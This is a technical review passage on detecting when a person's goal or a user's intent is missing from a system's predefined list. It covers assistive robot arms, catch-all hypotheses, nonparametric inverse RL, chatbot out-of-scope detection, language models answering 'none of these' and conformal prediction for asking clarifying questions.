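Zurek and colleagues recruited 11 people to steer a simulated arm with a keyboard, because the Covid-19 pandemic prevented tests on a real one. The tasks were to reach a listed goal, to reach an unlisted goal and to pour from a cup at an unlisted location. The researchers compared unassisted control with two assistive systems. One estimated β, and the other fixed β at 1 and took more control as the arm approached the predicted goal.

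For the listed goal, the system that estimated β required less effort and led to more accurate paths than no assistance. It was also no worse than the fixed system, within a margin the researchers specified. For the two unlisted tasks, it beat the fixed system on effort (p = 0.0005) and accuracy (p = 0.005). It was almost indistinguishable from no assistance, because β was so low that users had nearly all the control.

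The fixed system interfered with the unlisted tasks because the intended paths passed near a listed goal, and the robot pulled users towards it. In the pouring task, movements were smoother with the fixed system than with the others, apparently because the robot prevented people from pouring. A test that scored only smoothness would have favoured the fixed system.

Once the robot detected an unlisted goal, it could also learn it. Each participant gave five demonstrations of each unlisted task, from which the robot learned a new cost function to add to its list. On the pouring task, assistance using the learned cost function reduced effort and made movements more efficient than with no assistance. On the simpler task of reaching a new location, it reduced effort but did not improve accuracy. Participants rated every system poorly on the unlisted tasks except the one that had learned the new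 goal. For these users, receiving no assistance was better than being assisted toward the wrong goal, but it didn't feel helpful.

### What later work has added

A single β describes how well a whole reward function explains a person's behaviour. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, use a separate β for each feature, because a person may control one aspect of a task carefully and neglect another. With wᵢ for the weight of feature i and fᵢ for its total along a path, their model is:

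P(path) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ·wᵢ·fᵢ(path)), summing over every feature i

The demonstrations depend only on the product βᵢ·wᵢ. If that product is zero for distance from a laptop, the person may not care about the laptop (wᵢ = 0) or may have been too busy keeping the cup upright to think about it (βᵢ = 0). More demonstrations of the same kind can't distinguish these explanations, so the robot has to ask the person.

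To decide what to ask about, the robot measures how much each feature varies between demonstrations and compares this with the variation produced by simulated demonstrators who either controlled the feature or ignored it. High variation suggests that the real demonstrator neglected the feature, so the robot names it and requests more demonstrations.

In a study of 12 people using a real arm, demonstrations given after such an explanation improved the learned reward by 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the full range of rewards among the test paths. Demonstrations given without guidance lowered it by 0.018. But the explanation always named the right feature, so the study tested the benefit of asking, not the accuracy of detection. The method also assumes that the robot's list of features is complete, because the robot can't measure how much a feature varies if that feature isn't on the list.

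Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, replace the extra demonstrations with choices between pairs of paths. The robot discards what the demonstrations suggested about the neglected features and picks pairs that differ in them. In simulation, the reward after five questions was 13% higher on average than with the standard method, and the largest gain in any setting was 30.8%. If the robot wrongly flags a feature as neglected, it discards correct information about something the person taught well. The user study, also with 12 people, did not include such errors because the researchers gave the robot the correct diagnosis.

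Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, also address goals missing from the list. A language model keeps proposing new goals as a person steers a robot arm. The method keeps β constant and uses a simpler rule to detect a missing goal. For each proposed goal, the robot works out which direction it would move and compares that with the user's joystick input. If the input is more than 90 degrees away from all of these directions, the robot stops assisting, and the language model uses the mismatch in its next proposals.

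The 90-degree rule is quick, but it misses many wrong goals. A proposed goal still passes the check if the user steers 60 degrees away from the movement for that goal. As further protection, the robot assists only when it assigns a goal a probability above 80%, and even then it contributes only 10% of the movement. In a study of 12 people, 11 preferred this system to three alternatives, including direct control. The study compared complete systems, so it doesn't show how much the rule contributed.

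*Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) also drops the predefined list of goals, but it builds a finite list from what the robot's camera can see. The recent papers have better methods for asking people questions and proposing goals than the early ones, but they provide little new evidence on how reliably a low β indicates that a goal is missing.

### Adding a hypothesis for "something else"

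A more direct approach is to add "none of these" to the list of candidate goals. This *catch-all hypothesis* has its own prior and likelihood, and its probability is updated with Bayes' rule like that of any other goal.

In the earlier example with two listed goals, the observed actions had likelihoods of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹, and the first goal had a posterior of 99.9%. Suppose the designer adds a catch-all with a prior of 0.1 and a likelihood of 10⁻⁴, and gives each listed goal a prior of 0.45. The products of prior and likelihood are 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ and 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the listed goals and 10⁻⁵ for the catch-all. The catch-all therefore has a posterior of 10⁻⁵ / (1.045 × 10⁻⁵), or about 96%.

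In the other version of the example, the listed goals had likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.0009 and the same posteriors as before. With the same catch-all added, the better goal has 99.9% of the probability and the catch-all has about 0.002%, so the posterior can now distinguish a good fit from a bad one.

The prior has a natural value, which is the designer's estimate of q, the out-of-set rate. The likelihood is much harder to choose. In principle, it is an average over every unlisted goal:

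P(O | something else) = Σ P(O | g)·P(g | something else), summing over every unlisted goal g

Calculating this would require the list of goals that the designer doesn't have. The answer depends heavily on what the designer puts in its place:

| Likelihood of the catch-all | Its posterior |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 96% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 69% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 18% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.2% |

One option is to assume that a person with an unlisted goal acts at random, which amounts to adding a single hypothesis with β = 0. Any particular sequence of four choices from ten options each then has a likelihood of 10⁻⁴. But people with unlisted goals don't act at random, and some of their actions will suit a listed goal quite well.

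The agent spelling BAD shows how much this can delay detection. Suppose each of the first six actions has a probability of 0.5 under SAD and 0.1 under the catch-all, which treats actions as random. Together, those actions are 5⁶, or about 15,600, times more likely under SAD. The agent then picks up B and puts it on top. If each of these two actions has a probability of 0.001 under SAD, together they are only 10,000 times more likely under the catch-all. With priors of 0.1 for the catch-all and 0.3 for each listed word, the catch-all's posterior is no more than about 18%, even though the agent has finished spelling a word that isn't on the list. Scoring only the most recent actions would reveal the change sooner, but it would also make the system more sensitive to ordinary slips.

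Bobu and colleagues' method for corrections contains something very like a catch-all, although they don't call it one. When no known feature explains a push, their model treats the resulting changes in the robot's features as random noise around its planned path. The designer chooses how widely that noise spreads. If the spread is far too narrow or far too wide, the likelihood of this explanation falls towards zero, and the robot goes back to learning from every push. The researchers set the spread using their recordings of people's corrections, and describe the lack of an automatic method as a limitation.

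Philosophers of science face the same problem, since the true theory may be one that nobody has thought of. In a 1970 essay on scientific inference, Abner Shimony discussed the catch-all as a way to reserve some probability for such theories. In 2016, Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn proposed open-minded Bayesianism, which describes the catch-all with a set of probability assignments instead of a single one. When someone proposes a new theory, its probability comes out of the catch-all, and the ratios between the old theories' probabilities stay the same.

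In goal recognition, using a set of values would be less convenient than using a single number, but it would show the uncertainty. If a designer considered every likelihood from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴ reasonable for the catch-all, its posterior would range from 0.2% to 96%, and the system could not determine whether the goal was on its list.

The rule for new theories also suggests how to add a goal. Suppose the designer thinks of a third goal and gives it a prior of 0.06, taken from the catch-all's 0.1, leaving the two original goals at 0.45 each. If the observed actions have a likelihood of 0.01 under the new goal, its posterior is about 99%. That figure would be too high if the designer had invented the goal to explain those same actions, so the goal should also have to predict new actions.

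### Letting the number of goals grow

Nonparametric IRL provides a catch-all with a definite likelihood. It groups demonstrations that share a reward function and can open a new group when a demonstration fits none of the existing ones. *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL* (2020) describes an early version by Choi and Kim (2013), which uses a statistical model called a Dirichlet process and sets no limit on the number of reward functions.

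*Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a form of this model known as the Chinese restaurant process, in which each new demonstration is like a customer choosing between occupied tables and an empty one. If there are n earlier demonstrations, nⱼ of them in group j, the prior probabilities are:

P(joins group j) = nⱼ / (n + α)

P(starts a new group) = α / (n + α)

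The parameter α controls how readily new groups form. If α = 1 and nine earlier demonstrations are split into groups of six and three, a new demonstration has a 60% prior probability of joining the larger group, 30% of joining the smaller one and 10% of starting its own.

The 10% is the catch-all's prior. For the likelihood, the method averages over all the reward functions that its prior allows, which is possible because they are all built from the same known features. Relying on known features is also the method's main weakness as a detector, because it can detect that someone weighs time and corners in a new way, but not that they like parks if parks are not among the features.

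The prior probability of a new group also falls as demonstrations accumulate. With α = 1, it is 1% after 99 demonstrations and about 0.1% after 1,000, whatever the real out-of-set rate. In the earlier log of 1,000 requests, the Good-Turing estimate of that rate was 4%, which would take an α of about 42 to match. A designer with a log should therefore use it to set α, or have the method infer α from the data.

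A method can find the right number of groups and still put demonstrations in the wrong ones. Katupilla (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, tested such a method on a simulated 10-by-10 grid. With three types of demonstrator, it found three groups in every run, but the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for perfect sorting and averages 0 for random sorting, was only 0.48 to 0.58. Katupilla attributes this to the types often behaving similarly despite their different preferences.

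A person can also change goals partway through a demonstration. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a method by Michini and colleagues that splits a single path into as many parts as necessary and infers a subgoal for each. According to the survey, the likelihoods take a lot of computation when paths are long or there are many possible states. More flexible splitting probably also makes missing goals harder to notice, since almost any path looks sensible in short enough pieces.

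### Clumsy users, correlated features and flexible models

The formula for β uses only the excess cost, whatever caused it. A user with a tremor who is heading for a listed goal might have an excess cost of 140 when tk is 140, which gives β = 0.5. The robot would then stop assisting someone who probably wants help. Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that a very noisy user can appear to be doing something new. They did not test this case, since they recruited their 11 participants from a university campus and most had technical backgrounds.

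A designer could reduce these false alarms by first measuring each user's β on a few listed goals. If a person's β is usually about 0.5, the robot could keep helping at that level and treat a fall to 0.1 as the warning. This would not help with a user whose control varies from day to day.

People can also look clumsy because the robot scores movements by a measure that doesn't match how people naturally move. When Bobu and colleagues asked people to keep the cup close to the table, the robot added up the cup's distance from the table along the whole path. The best path by that measure drops straight to the table and then moves along it, but most people lowered the cup gradually. The robot could not clearly identify the preference from a single demonstration, but it could after combining all 12. More generally, a low β can mean either that the reward function is missing or that the model of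 human behaviour is wrong.

The opposite error occurs when the robot attributes behavior to a known feature but a missing one caused it. In another test, Bobu and colleagues again asked people to keep the cup away from their bodies, but changed the starting position. Some paths that avoided the person now also avoided the laptop. From one of these, the robot inferred a high β and a preference for avoiding the laptop. Other people took a shorter path that did not avoid the laptop, and the example shown from that group produced a low β for every reward function. From all 12 demonstrations combined, the robot assigned too much probability to the laptop explanation, but inferred a lower β than when people really were avoiding the laptop.

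This mistake is harmless while the laptop stays where it is, because avoiding the laptop also keeps the coffee away from the person. If someone moves the laptop to the other side of the table, the robot may start carrying coffee close to the person's body, and nothing in the original demonstrations would have revealed the problem beforehand.

Adding hypotheses makes such coincidences more common. If the movements for the proposed goals point in independent random directions, a user with an unlisted goal has a 50% chance of steering more than 90 degrees away from any given one. The 90-degree rule that Fu and colleagues use is triggered only when the user steers that far from all of them. At a given moment, the chance of this is 25% with two proposed goals and about 3% with five. A longer list is more likely to include the right goal, but when it doesn't, the robot is less likely to detect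 the omission.

Bobu and colleagues describe this as perhaps the biggest limitation of their approach. It also complicates Milli and colleagues' advice to give a robot too many features rather than too few. Extra features make it less likely that the important one is missing, but they also give the robot more ways to explain behaviour it has misunderstood.

More demonstrations can help if they differ from one another. Suppose a robot has 100 wrong hypotheses, and each has a 5% chance of fitting any one demonstration by accident. If the demonstrations are independent, on average five hypotheses will fit the first demonstration, 0.25 will fit the first two, and about 0.01 will fit the first three. Twelve demonstrations with the laptop and the person in the same places are not independent in this sense, so someone has to move the laptop to separate the two explanations.

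## Detecting an unknown intent in text

A chatbot has the same problem as a robot watching someone's movements, because a message that matches none of its intents still has a most likely label. The problem is easier to study in text because researchers don't have to invent out-of-scope queries, which made up 42% to 72% of the messages to the three *HINT3* chatbots. Designers have tried four main ways to detect these queries: a threshold on the classifier's confidence, a boundary around known messages, an extra class for everything else, and a language model that may answer "none of these".

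### Thresholds on the top probability

The simplest detector rejects a message if the classifier's highest probability is below a threshold. Suppose the bank's assistant scores a message 4 for a lost card, 1 for a balance check and 0 for a transfer. Normalising these raw scores gives the lost card a probability of 94%. A message with scores of −1, −4 and −5 also gets 94%, because only the differences between the scores affect the probabilities. The top probability therefore doesn't show that the classifier found little evidence for any intent in the second message.

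One remedy is to give each intent its own yes-or-no probability, 1 / (1 + exp(−score)), without dividing by a shared sum. The lost-card intent then gets 98% for the message with a score of 4 and 27% for the one with a score of −1, so a threshold of 50% separates them. DOC, a 2017 method, works this way. *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method* (Xu, Kang and Lü, 2026) reports results on Banking77, a dataset of 77 banking intents. With a quarter of the intents known, F1 on the out-of-scope class was 77% for DOC and 39% for a threshold on the top probability. Both scores are poor, since a program that rejected every message would score about 86%, because about 75% of the test messages were out of scope.

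A language model can also supply the confidence. In *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, Cook and Song (2026) tested eleven open-weight models on five datasets, including CLINC150 with "out of scope" as one of 151 labels. They measured how well confidence separated right labels from wrong ones using AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing. Methods that read the model's probabilities for the words of each label scored 0.74 to 0.77 on average. Asking the model how confident it was, or sampling its answer ten times, scored 0.57 to 0.66. These figures cover every kind of error, so a threshold might work better or worse for out-of-scope messages alone.

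### Boundaries around known messages

A second approach converts each message into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that messages with similar meanings are close together. A message far from all the training examples is probably out of scope.

Xu and colleagues split each intent's training messages into two clusters, since people can word the same request in quite different ways. They then draw a boundary around each cluster:

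radius = average distance from the centre + λ × standard deviation of those distances

The detector divides a new message's distance from each cluster's centre by that cluster's radius. If every ratio is above 1, the message is outside every boundary and the detector rejects it. For a cluster with an average distance of 10, a standard deviation of 2 and λ = 0.5, the radius is 11, so a message 12.1 from its centre has a ratio of 1.1.

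A small λ catches more unknown messages but also rejects more known ones. If the distances follow a normal distribution, λ = 0.5 leaves 31% of a cluster's own training messages outside its boundary. Some of these will fall inside another cluster's boundary, and the rest will be wrongly flagged as unknown. This may explain an uneven result on CLINC150, where Xu and colleagues used that value. With 75% of the intents known, their method had the highest out-of-scope F1 of the eight they compared, at 87.1%. Its average F1 on known intents was 66.3%, compared with 89.0% for ADB, an older boundary method. Xu and colleagues attribute the low score to the small models that choose between intents once a message has passed the boundary check, but a tight boundary would also lower it.

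Distance also fails when a message with an unknown intent resembles messages with a known one. For example, "My card expires next week" is likely to be close to messages about lost cards, whichever embedding the designer uses.

### An extra class, and the first CLINC150 results

The designer can instead collect out-of-scope messages and train the classifier to recognise them as one more class. But these messages have nothing in common, so examples about sports results and postcodes may not help the classifier reject a question about card expiry dates.

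Larson and colleagues compared this approach with thresholds when they released CLINC150 in 2019. Their strongest classifier on known intents was BERT, a language model they trained further on the dataset.

| Classifier and detector | In-scope accuracy | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, threshold | 96.2% | 52.3% |
| BERT, extra class with 100 examples | 96.9% | 40.3% |
| BERT, extra class with 250 examples | 96.7% | 59.2% |
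| Rasa, extra class with 250 examples | 90.9% | 66.0% |
| Support vector machine, extra class with 100 examples | 91.0% | 14.5% |

When trained with 100 out-of-scope examples, BERT classified 97% of supported requests correctly but assigned a listed intent to about 600 of the 1,000 unsupported ones. The chatbot platform Rasa had the best detection rate in the study, at 66%. Results with thresholds were also erratic, and Rasa's detection rate with a threshold fell from 31.2% to 1.0% when the researchers halved the number of training messages per intent.

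Later classifiers of the same kind have done little better with the same data. In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, Rodrigues and Vas (2026) trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, with 250 out-of-scope examples. RoBERTa had an in-scope accuracy of 96.0% and a detection rate of 58.1%, almost the same as BERT seven years earlier.

### Two encoders and artificial examples

If real out-of-scope messages are scarce, a designer can make artificial ones. In *DROID*, Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues (2025) take the embeddings of two messages with different intents and choose a random point on the line between them. A point 40% of the way from a balance check to a transfer probably represents neither. They also add questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, as unrelated text.

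DROID combines two embeddings of each message, one from a general-purpose encoder and one from an encoder trained further on unlabelled chatbot messages. A small network then assigns a probability to each known intent and to the out-of-scope class. DROID chooses the most likely known intent if its probability is at least 0.7, and otherwise rejects the message.

The researchers tested DROID against 12 other methods on CLINC150, Banking77 and StackOverflow, a set of short programming questions on 20 topics. These are the results with 75% of the intents known, alongside DA-ADB, one of the strongest boundary methods:

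| Dataset | DROID, known F1 | DROID, out-of-scope F1 | DA-ADB, known F1 | DA-ADB, out-of-scope F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 93.2% | 92.5% | 88.4% | 86.0% |
| Banking77 | 89.1% | 91.2% | 85.9% | 69.4% |
| StackOverflow | 87.8% | 90.1% | 87.7% | 74.6% |

DROID's out-of-scope F1 on CLINC150 rises to 98.6% when only 25% of the intents are known, but a high score is easier to reach in that setting. Out-of-scope messages then make up 80% of the test, so rejecting every message would give an F1 of 89%. With 75% of the intents known, they make up about 41%, and rejecting every message would give only 58%.

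The size of DROID's lead is uncertain. Most of Rashwan and colleagues' figures for the older methods match Xu and colleagues' figures to two decimal places, although the two papers describe different tests. For Banking77, Rashwan and colleagues add 1,200 out-of-scope messages from CLINC150, while Xu and colleagues describe using only Banking77. At least one of the papers must therefore compare its method with results from a different test. CLINC150's messages cover many topics besides banking, so adding them probably makes detection easier.

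Rashwan and colleagues write that they tuned the threshold using only messages with known intents, but their description of the data shows that the validation set also contained 221 unrelated messages. A designer who copied the method without any unrelated messages might choose a worse threshold.

### Passing uncertain messages to a language model

*Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs* (Arora, Jain and Merugu, 2024) combines the speed of a small classifier with a large language model's broader knowledge of what people might ask. The system runs the classifier on each message several times with random parts of its network switched off, and passes the message to the language model if the predictions vary too much. Across six datasets, the system came within about four points of the language model's F1 and took roughly half the time.

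Zaera and colleagues test uncertainty with less computation by measuring how accurately a stored set of typical patterns can reconstruct a new message's embedding. If the reconstruction error is large, the system sends the message to Llama 3.1-8B, an open-weight language model, with descriptions of the classifier's three likeliest intents. The language model selects one of the three, or none if none fits.

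The researchers taught the model to answer "out of scope" by pairing ordinary training messages with three wrong intents and marking that answer as correct. The model could therefore learn to reject a list of intents without seeing any real out-of-scope messages.

They tested this on 6,492 messages from users of their company's assistant, which has 42 intents. When the language model handled every message, the extra training raised its detection rate from 40% to 70% and its in-scope accuracy from 77% to 86%. Precision stayed at about 51%, so about half of the messages the model rejected were in scope. On the three *HINT3* chatbots, the same training lowered in-scope accuracy, most sharply for the mattress seller, where it fell from 81% to 74%.

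Across those three chatbots, the routed system averaged an F1 of 76.1%. Claude 3 Haiku, a much older and smaller model than those now available, scored 74.5% by itself in the 2024 experiments. Routing also has a limit that a better language model can't remove, because when the classifier misclassifies a near miss with high confidence, the message never reaches the language model.

Castillo-López, de Chalendar and Semmar (2025), in *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations*, applied routing to conversations between three or more people. They trained five copies of BERT with ten examples per intent and passed a message to a language model when the copies disagreed. One version gave the language model all the intents, and another gave it only BERT's most likely intents, just enough for their probabilities to total 85%.

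The clearest gains were in conversations between hospital visitors and a receptionist robot with eight intents. Shortening the list cut it by about half:

| Language model, combined with BERT | Out-of-scope F1, full list | Out-of-scope F1, shortened list |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8×7B | 13.3% | 40.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.0% | 12.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B (distilled) | 33.3% | 45.0% |

All three improved, but the test contained only 160 messages, and the reported percentages imply that only 27 of them were out of scope. BERT alone scored 40.7%, so only the DeepSeek combination clearly beat it.

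The gains did not carry over to television dialogue labeled with 30 intents. Shortening the list by about 80% raised DeepSeek's out-of-scope F1 only from 28.5% to 29.5% and lowered Llama 3's from 8.7% to 7.4%. BERT alone scored 49.4%. People given ten examples per intent scored 62.8%, so the labels themselves were part of the difficulty.

Shortening a list of intents can also remove the right one. In both sets of conversations, the shortened list kept the right intent a little over 90% of the time. For most of the remaining messages, the language model could answer "none of these" and be correct about the shortened list but wrong about what the system supports.

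### Language models that may answer "none of these"

Instead of using a classifier, a designer can give a language model the whole list of intents and let it answer that none of them fits. Rodrigues and Vas did this on CLINC150 with Claude Haiku 4.5, giving it the names of the intents but no training examples. Claude detected 85.6% of out-of-scope messages, compared with 58.1% for RoBERTa, but its in-scope accuracy was lower, at 89.2% compared with 96.0%. Judging by their F1 scores, Claude wrongly rejected about 3.5% of in-scope messages and RoBERTa about 0.2%.

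Overall accuracy was nearly the same, at 88.5% for Claude and 89.1% for RoBERTa, because 18% of the messages were out of scope. With these detection rates, RoBERTa is more accurate overall if the out-of-scope share, q, is below about 20%, and Claude is if it is above. At the mattress chatbot's q of 42%, Claude would lead 88% to 80%.

Claude could also use a new list of intents without retraining. When the researchers split CLINC150 into two sets of 75 intents, a RoBERTa model trained on one set scored 0% on the other because it could not produce the new labels. Claude scored about 94% on both. Avoiding retraining makes it practical to update a chatbot's intents often, but someone still has to notice which intents are missing.

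Some more recent models do not detect missing intents well. Laskar, Fu and TN (2026), in *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification*, tested 22 models on lists of 4 to 21 options. Nine were decision models, which return a choice from a supplied list and a probability for each option instead of writing text. Of the 762 messages, 618 matched a listed intent, and the correct answer for the other 144 was "no intent".

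| Model | Type | Accuracy on listed intents | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenJev | Decision model | 92.2% | 27.1% |
| JEV | Decision model | 92.1% | 21.5% |
| GPT-6-Luna-Decisions | Decision model | 89.8% | 25.0% |
| Gemini-Decision-1 | Decision model | 83.3% | 86.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Language model | 90.5% | 29.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Language model | 87.5% | 56.9% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | Language model | 86.4% | 81.3% |
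| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Language model | 86.4% | 84.7% |

A closed-set evaluation would rank OpenJev and JEV first and Gemini-Decision-1 last. That ranking would mislead most designers, because JEV is more accurate overall than Gemini-Decision-1 only if q is below about 12%. At q = 50%, Gemini-Decision-1 would classify about 85% of messages correctly and JEV about 57%.

The earlier formula for real accuracy kept systems in the same order only because they always chose an intent from the list. When systems can also answer that no listed intent fits, a closed-set test can rank them in the wrong order because it favors those that rarely give that answer.

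In this test, models available at the same time differed greatly in their ability to reject a list that lacked the right intent. The messages were synthetic, so the test doesn't measure how often real callers have an intent that isn't on the list.

### Why language models choose a listed option

Longer lists seem to be part of the reason. In *Beyond the Known*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) tested an early version of ChatGPT with 5 to 40 listed intents and messages from 20 unlisted ones. They compared it with UniNL, a detector they trained on the listed intents.

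| Listed intents | Detection rate, ChatGPT | ChatGPT with one example per intent | UniNL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 72.6% | 88.5% | 90.9% |
| 10 | 51.7% | 76.8% | 89.1% |
| 20 | 48.5% | 62.4% | 87.9% |
| 40 | 31.9% | 45.6% | 77.3% |

To reject a whole list, a model must judge every intent unsuitable, and each extra intent is another chance for a false match. If each wrong intent independently had about a 6% chance of seeming to fit, the detection rate would be 73% with five intents and 53% with ten, close to ChatGPT's results. But it would be only 8% with 40, so false matches aren't independent. A message that resembles one intent about payments may also resemble others.

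Broad labels also make out-of-scope messages harder to reject. Arora and colleagues (2024) combined up to five specific intents into one and varied the number of labels from one to five. The language models became worse at separating in-scope from out-of-scope messages as the labels became broader or more numerous. Their accuracy on known intents hardly changed as the labels broadened, so a test with only known intents would have missed the problem. Merging "delivery date" and "delivery area" into "delivery" shortens the list, but it also makes the label a more plausible match for unsupported delivery questions.

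The number of listed intents cannot fully explain the detection rates. Claude Haiku 4.5 detected 85.6% of out-of-scope messages in CLINC150, which has 150 intents, while the newer Haiku 5.5 detected 29.2% in the contact-centre test, which has at most 21. The two tests used different prompts and messages, and the out-of-scope messages in the contact-centre test may have been closer to the listed intents. Haiku 4.5 may also have seen CLINC150 in training, because it has been public since 2019.

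Training probably matters a lot. Zaera and colleagues greatly improved detection on their own data by training a model on lists without a right answer. Among the decision models, Gemini-Decision-1 detected 86.8% of missing intents and GPT-6-Luna-Decisions 25.0%, although both return the same kind of output. If a model's training examples nearly always include a right answer, choosing the best match will usually score well. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by comparing otherwise identical training runs for these models.

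Experiments with multiple-choice questions support parts of this account. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the correct option from 1,118 mathematics questions and let models abstain. On questions that each model had answered correctly in all three earlier runs, GPT-5 still chose a wrong option 10% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 19% of the time. Ignorance is an unlikely explanation for these errors, since the models had repeatedly answered the same questions correctly.

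Gemini 3.0 Flash chose a wrong option on 31% of these questions when the prompt mentioned only a penalty for wrong answers, but on 9% when the prompt included an instruction to abstain if no option was valid. Raising the stated penalty from half a point to two made a difference of less than two percentage points for every model. A designer should therefore tell the model that the list of options may be incomplete, and not rely on warnings about penalties.

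Plausible wrong options are harder to reject than random ones, just as near misses are harder for chatbots to reject. In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026), decision models chose "none of the above" for 93% to 100% of lists of random wrong options. When the wrong options were plausible, they did so for 79% to 88% of lists on general-knowledge questions and only 7% to 37% on cases from the European Court of Human Rights.

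A model's confidence may not reveal that the correct answer is missing from its options. *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) removed the correct option from questions about videos and found that six models stayed almost as confident and gave "none of the above" a probability close to zero. Choosing "none" also doesn't prove that a model understood why. In *RealFin* (2026), several models chose it for more than 85% of finance questions with missing information but gave a correct explanation for only 8% to 30%.

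Long lists also make models more likely to choose the wrong option. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) reports that accuracy fell as lists grew, in tests with up to 640 options, even when models reasoned step by step. In *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026), one small model's accuracy fell from 85% with 20 options to 2% with 50, because the descriptions no longer fitted into its input. These results are about choosing the right option, but a model also has to read the options to judge that none of them fits.

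### Calibrating when to ask

A system can keep several options and ask the user, instead of choosing one or rejecting them all. Conformal prediction uses past cases with known answers to set the threshold for keeping an option. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren et al., 2023) applies this method to spoken or written instructions in a robot planner called KnowNo.

Suppose someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. A language model proposes several next steps. KnowNo adds "an option not listed here" and reads the model's probability for every option.

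To calibrate the threshold, the designer collects N situations and records the right option for each. If none of the proposed steps is right, the right option is "not listed here". Each situation gets a score:

score = 1 − probability that the model gave to the right option

The designer sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one at position ⌈(N + 1) × (1 − ε)⌉, where N is the number of situations, ε is the acceptable failure rate, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 situations and ε = 10%, that is the 90th score. If the 90th score is 0.85, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − 0.85 = 0.15.

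If the plastic bowl has a probability of 0.62 and the metal one has 0.25, the robot keeps both and asks which one the person means. If the plastic bowl has 0.88 and everything else is below 0.15, only one option remains and the robot acts. When the only remaining option is "not listed here", the robot has nothing to carry out, so it also needs help.

The kept options will include the right one at least 90% of the time, on average over calibration sets and new situations. This holds even if the language model's probabilities are inaccurate. Inaccurate probabilities lower the threshold, which keeps more options in the set and leads to more questions.

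The guarantee assumes that new situations come from the same distribution as the calibration situations, including the share with missing goals. Suppose every calibration situation had a right answer among the proposed steps, but 20% of real users want something else. If the model always gives "not listed here" a probability below the threshold, the set contains the right option for 90% of the users whose goal is listed and for none of the rest, so coverage falls to 0.8 × 90% = 72%.

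Including missing goals in the calibration data restores the overall guarantee but may not protect the people who have those goals. If these people make up 5% of cases and the acceptable failure rate is 10%, the robot can fail all of them and still meet its target. If they make up 30%, the robot must succeed in at least two-thirds of their cases to reach 90% overall, even if it succeeds in all the others.

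A designer can set a separate threshold for "not listed here", using only calibration cases in which the person's goal is missing from the list. A 90% guarantee for these cases needs at least nine of them, because with fewer the formula has no score to select. With so few cases, the threshold could be very low and the robot might ask almost every time. Even with hundreds, the guarantee would cover only missing goals drawn from the same distribution as the calibration cases. Deleting familiar goals from a list would not necessarily produce cases that represent the missing goals the robot will encounter in use.

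Chatbots can use the same approach. Rashwan and colleagues mention CICC, a method that turns a classifier's uncertainty into clarification questions with a coverage guarantee. If a question offers only listed intents, a user with a different intent can still be forced into a wrong answer, so the question should include an option such as "my question is about something else".

### What a question costs

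Every question takes some of the user's time, and many are unnecessary. JEV's contact-centre results give a rough estimate of how many. Laskar and colleagues found that JEV was right 97.1% of the time when its probability was at least 0.9, with 14 errors, which implies about 480 such answers among the 762 messages. JEV made about 162 errors in total, so about 148 of them were in the other 280 or so messages.

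If the chatbot asked a question whenever JEV's probability was below 0.9, and the reply always settled the matter, it would ask about 1.9 questions for each error it prevented. This is worthwhile if a wrong answer is more than about twice as bad for the user as being asked a question. Asking about the confident answers as well would take about 34 more questions for each additional error prevented, which makes sense only if mistakes are very harmful, as they might be with a metal bowl and a microwave.

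JEV assigned a listed intent to about 113 of the 144 messages that matched none, but its confidence reached the threshold for only 12 of them. Asking users about the rest would reduce the share of the 144 messages given a wrong intent from 78% to 8%. However, between 24% and 29% of users with a listed intent would also have to answer a question, even though JEV had already classified most of their messages correctly.

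A system can reduce these interruptions by consulting a stronger model before asking the user. Gemini 3.8 Flash cost $1.73 per 1,000 requests in this study and JEV cost $0.09, so sending every message to JEV and about 37% of them to Gemini as well would cost roughly $0.73 per 1,000 messages. The user would also wait longer. In the CLINC150 comparison, Claude Haiku 4.5 typically took about a second to respond, while RoBERTa took 2.4 milliseconds. A second's wait is usually less annoying than an unnecessary question, but the stronger model can also give a wrong answer with high confidence, and then the system won't ask the user.

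## Inferring goals without a list

A system that correctly answers "none of these" still hasn't identified the person's goal. To do that, it needs a way to generate possible goals and tell which of them explain the person's behaviour. Nonparametric IRL can do this only for goals that are new weightings of known features. Other methods generate goals as words, sentences, logical formulas or computer programs.

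### Proposing goals and filtering them

When a friend walks to the kitchen, people quickly think of a snack or a cup of tea, without running through everything the friend might want. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* that people can do this because they know which subgoals usually go together. Someone who has boiled a kettle will probably add tea, so an observer can guess the whole goal from its first part.

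Their algorithm, open-ended sequential inverse plan search (open-ended SIPS), combines such guesses with inverse planning. They built it for the blocks task, but without a list of words. After each action, the algorithm:

1. proposes N words that complete letters already stacked, using a model of which letters tend to follow one another in English;
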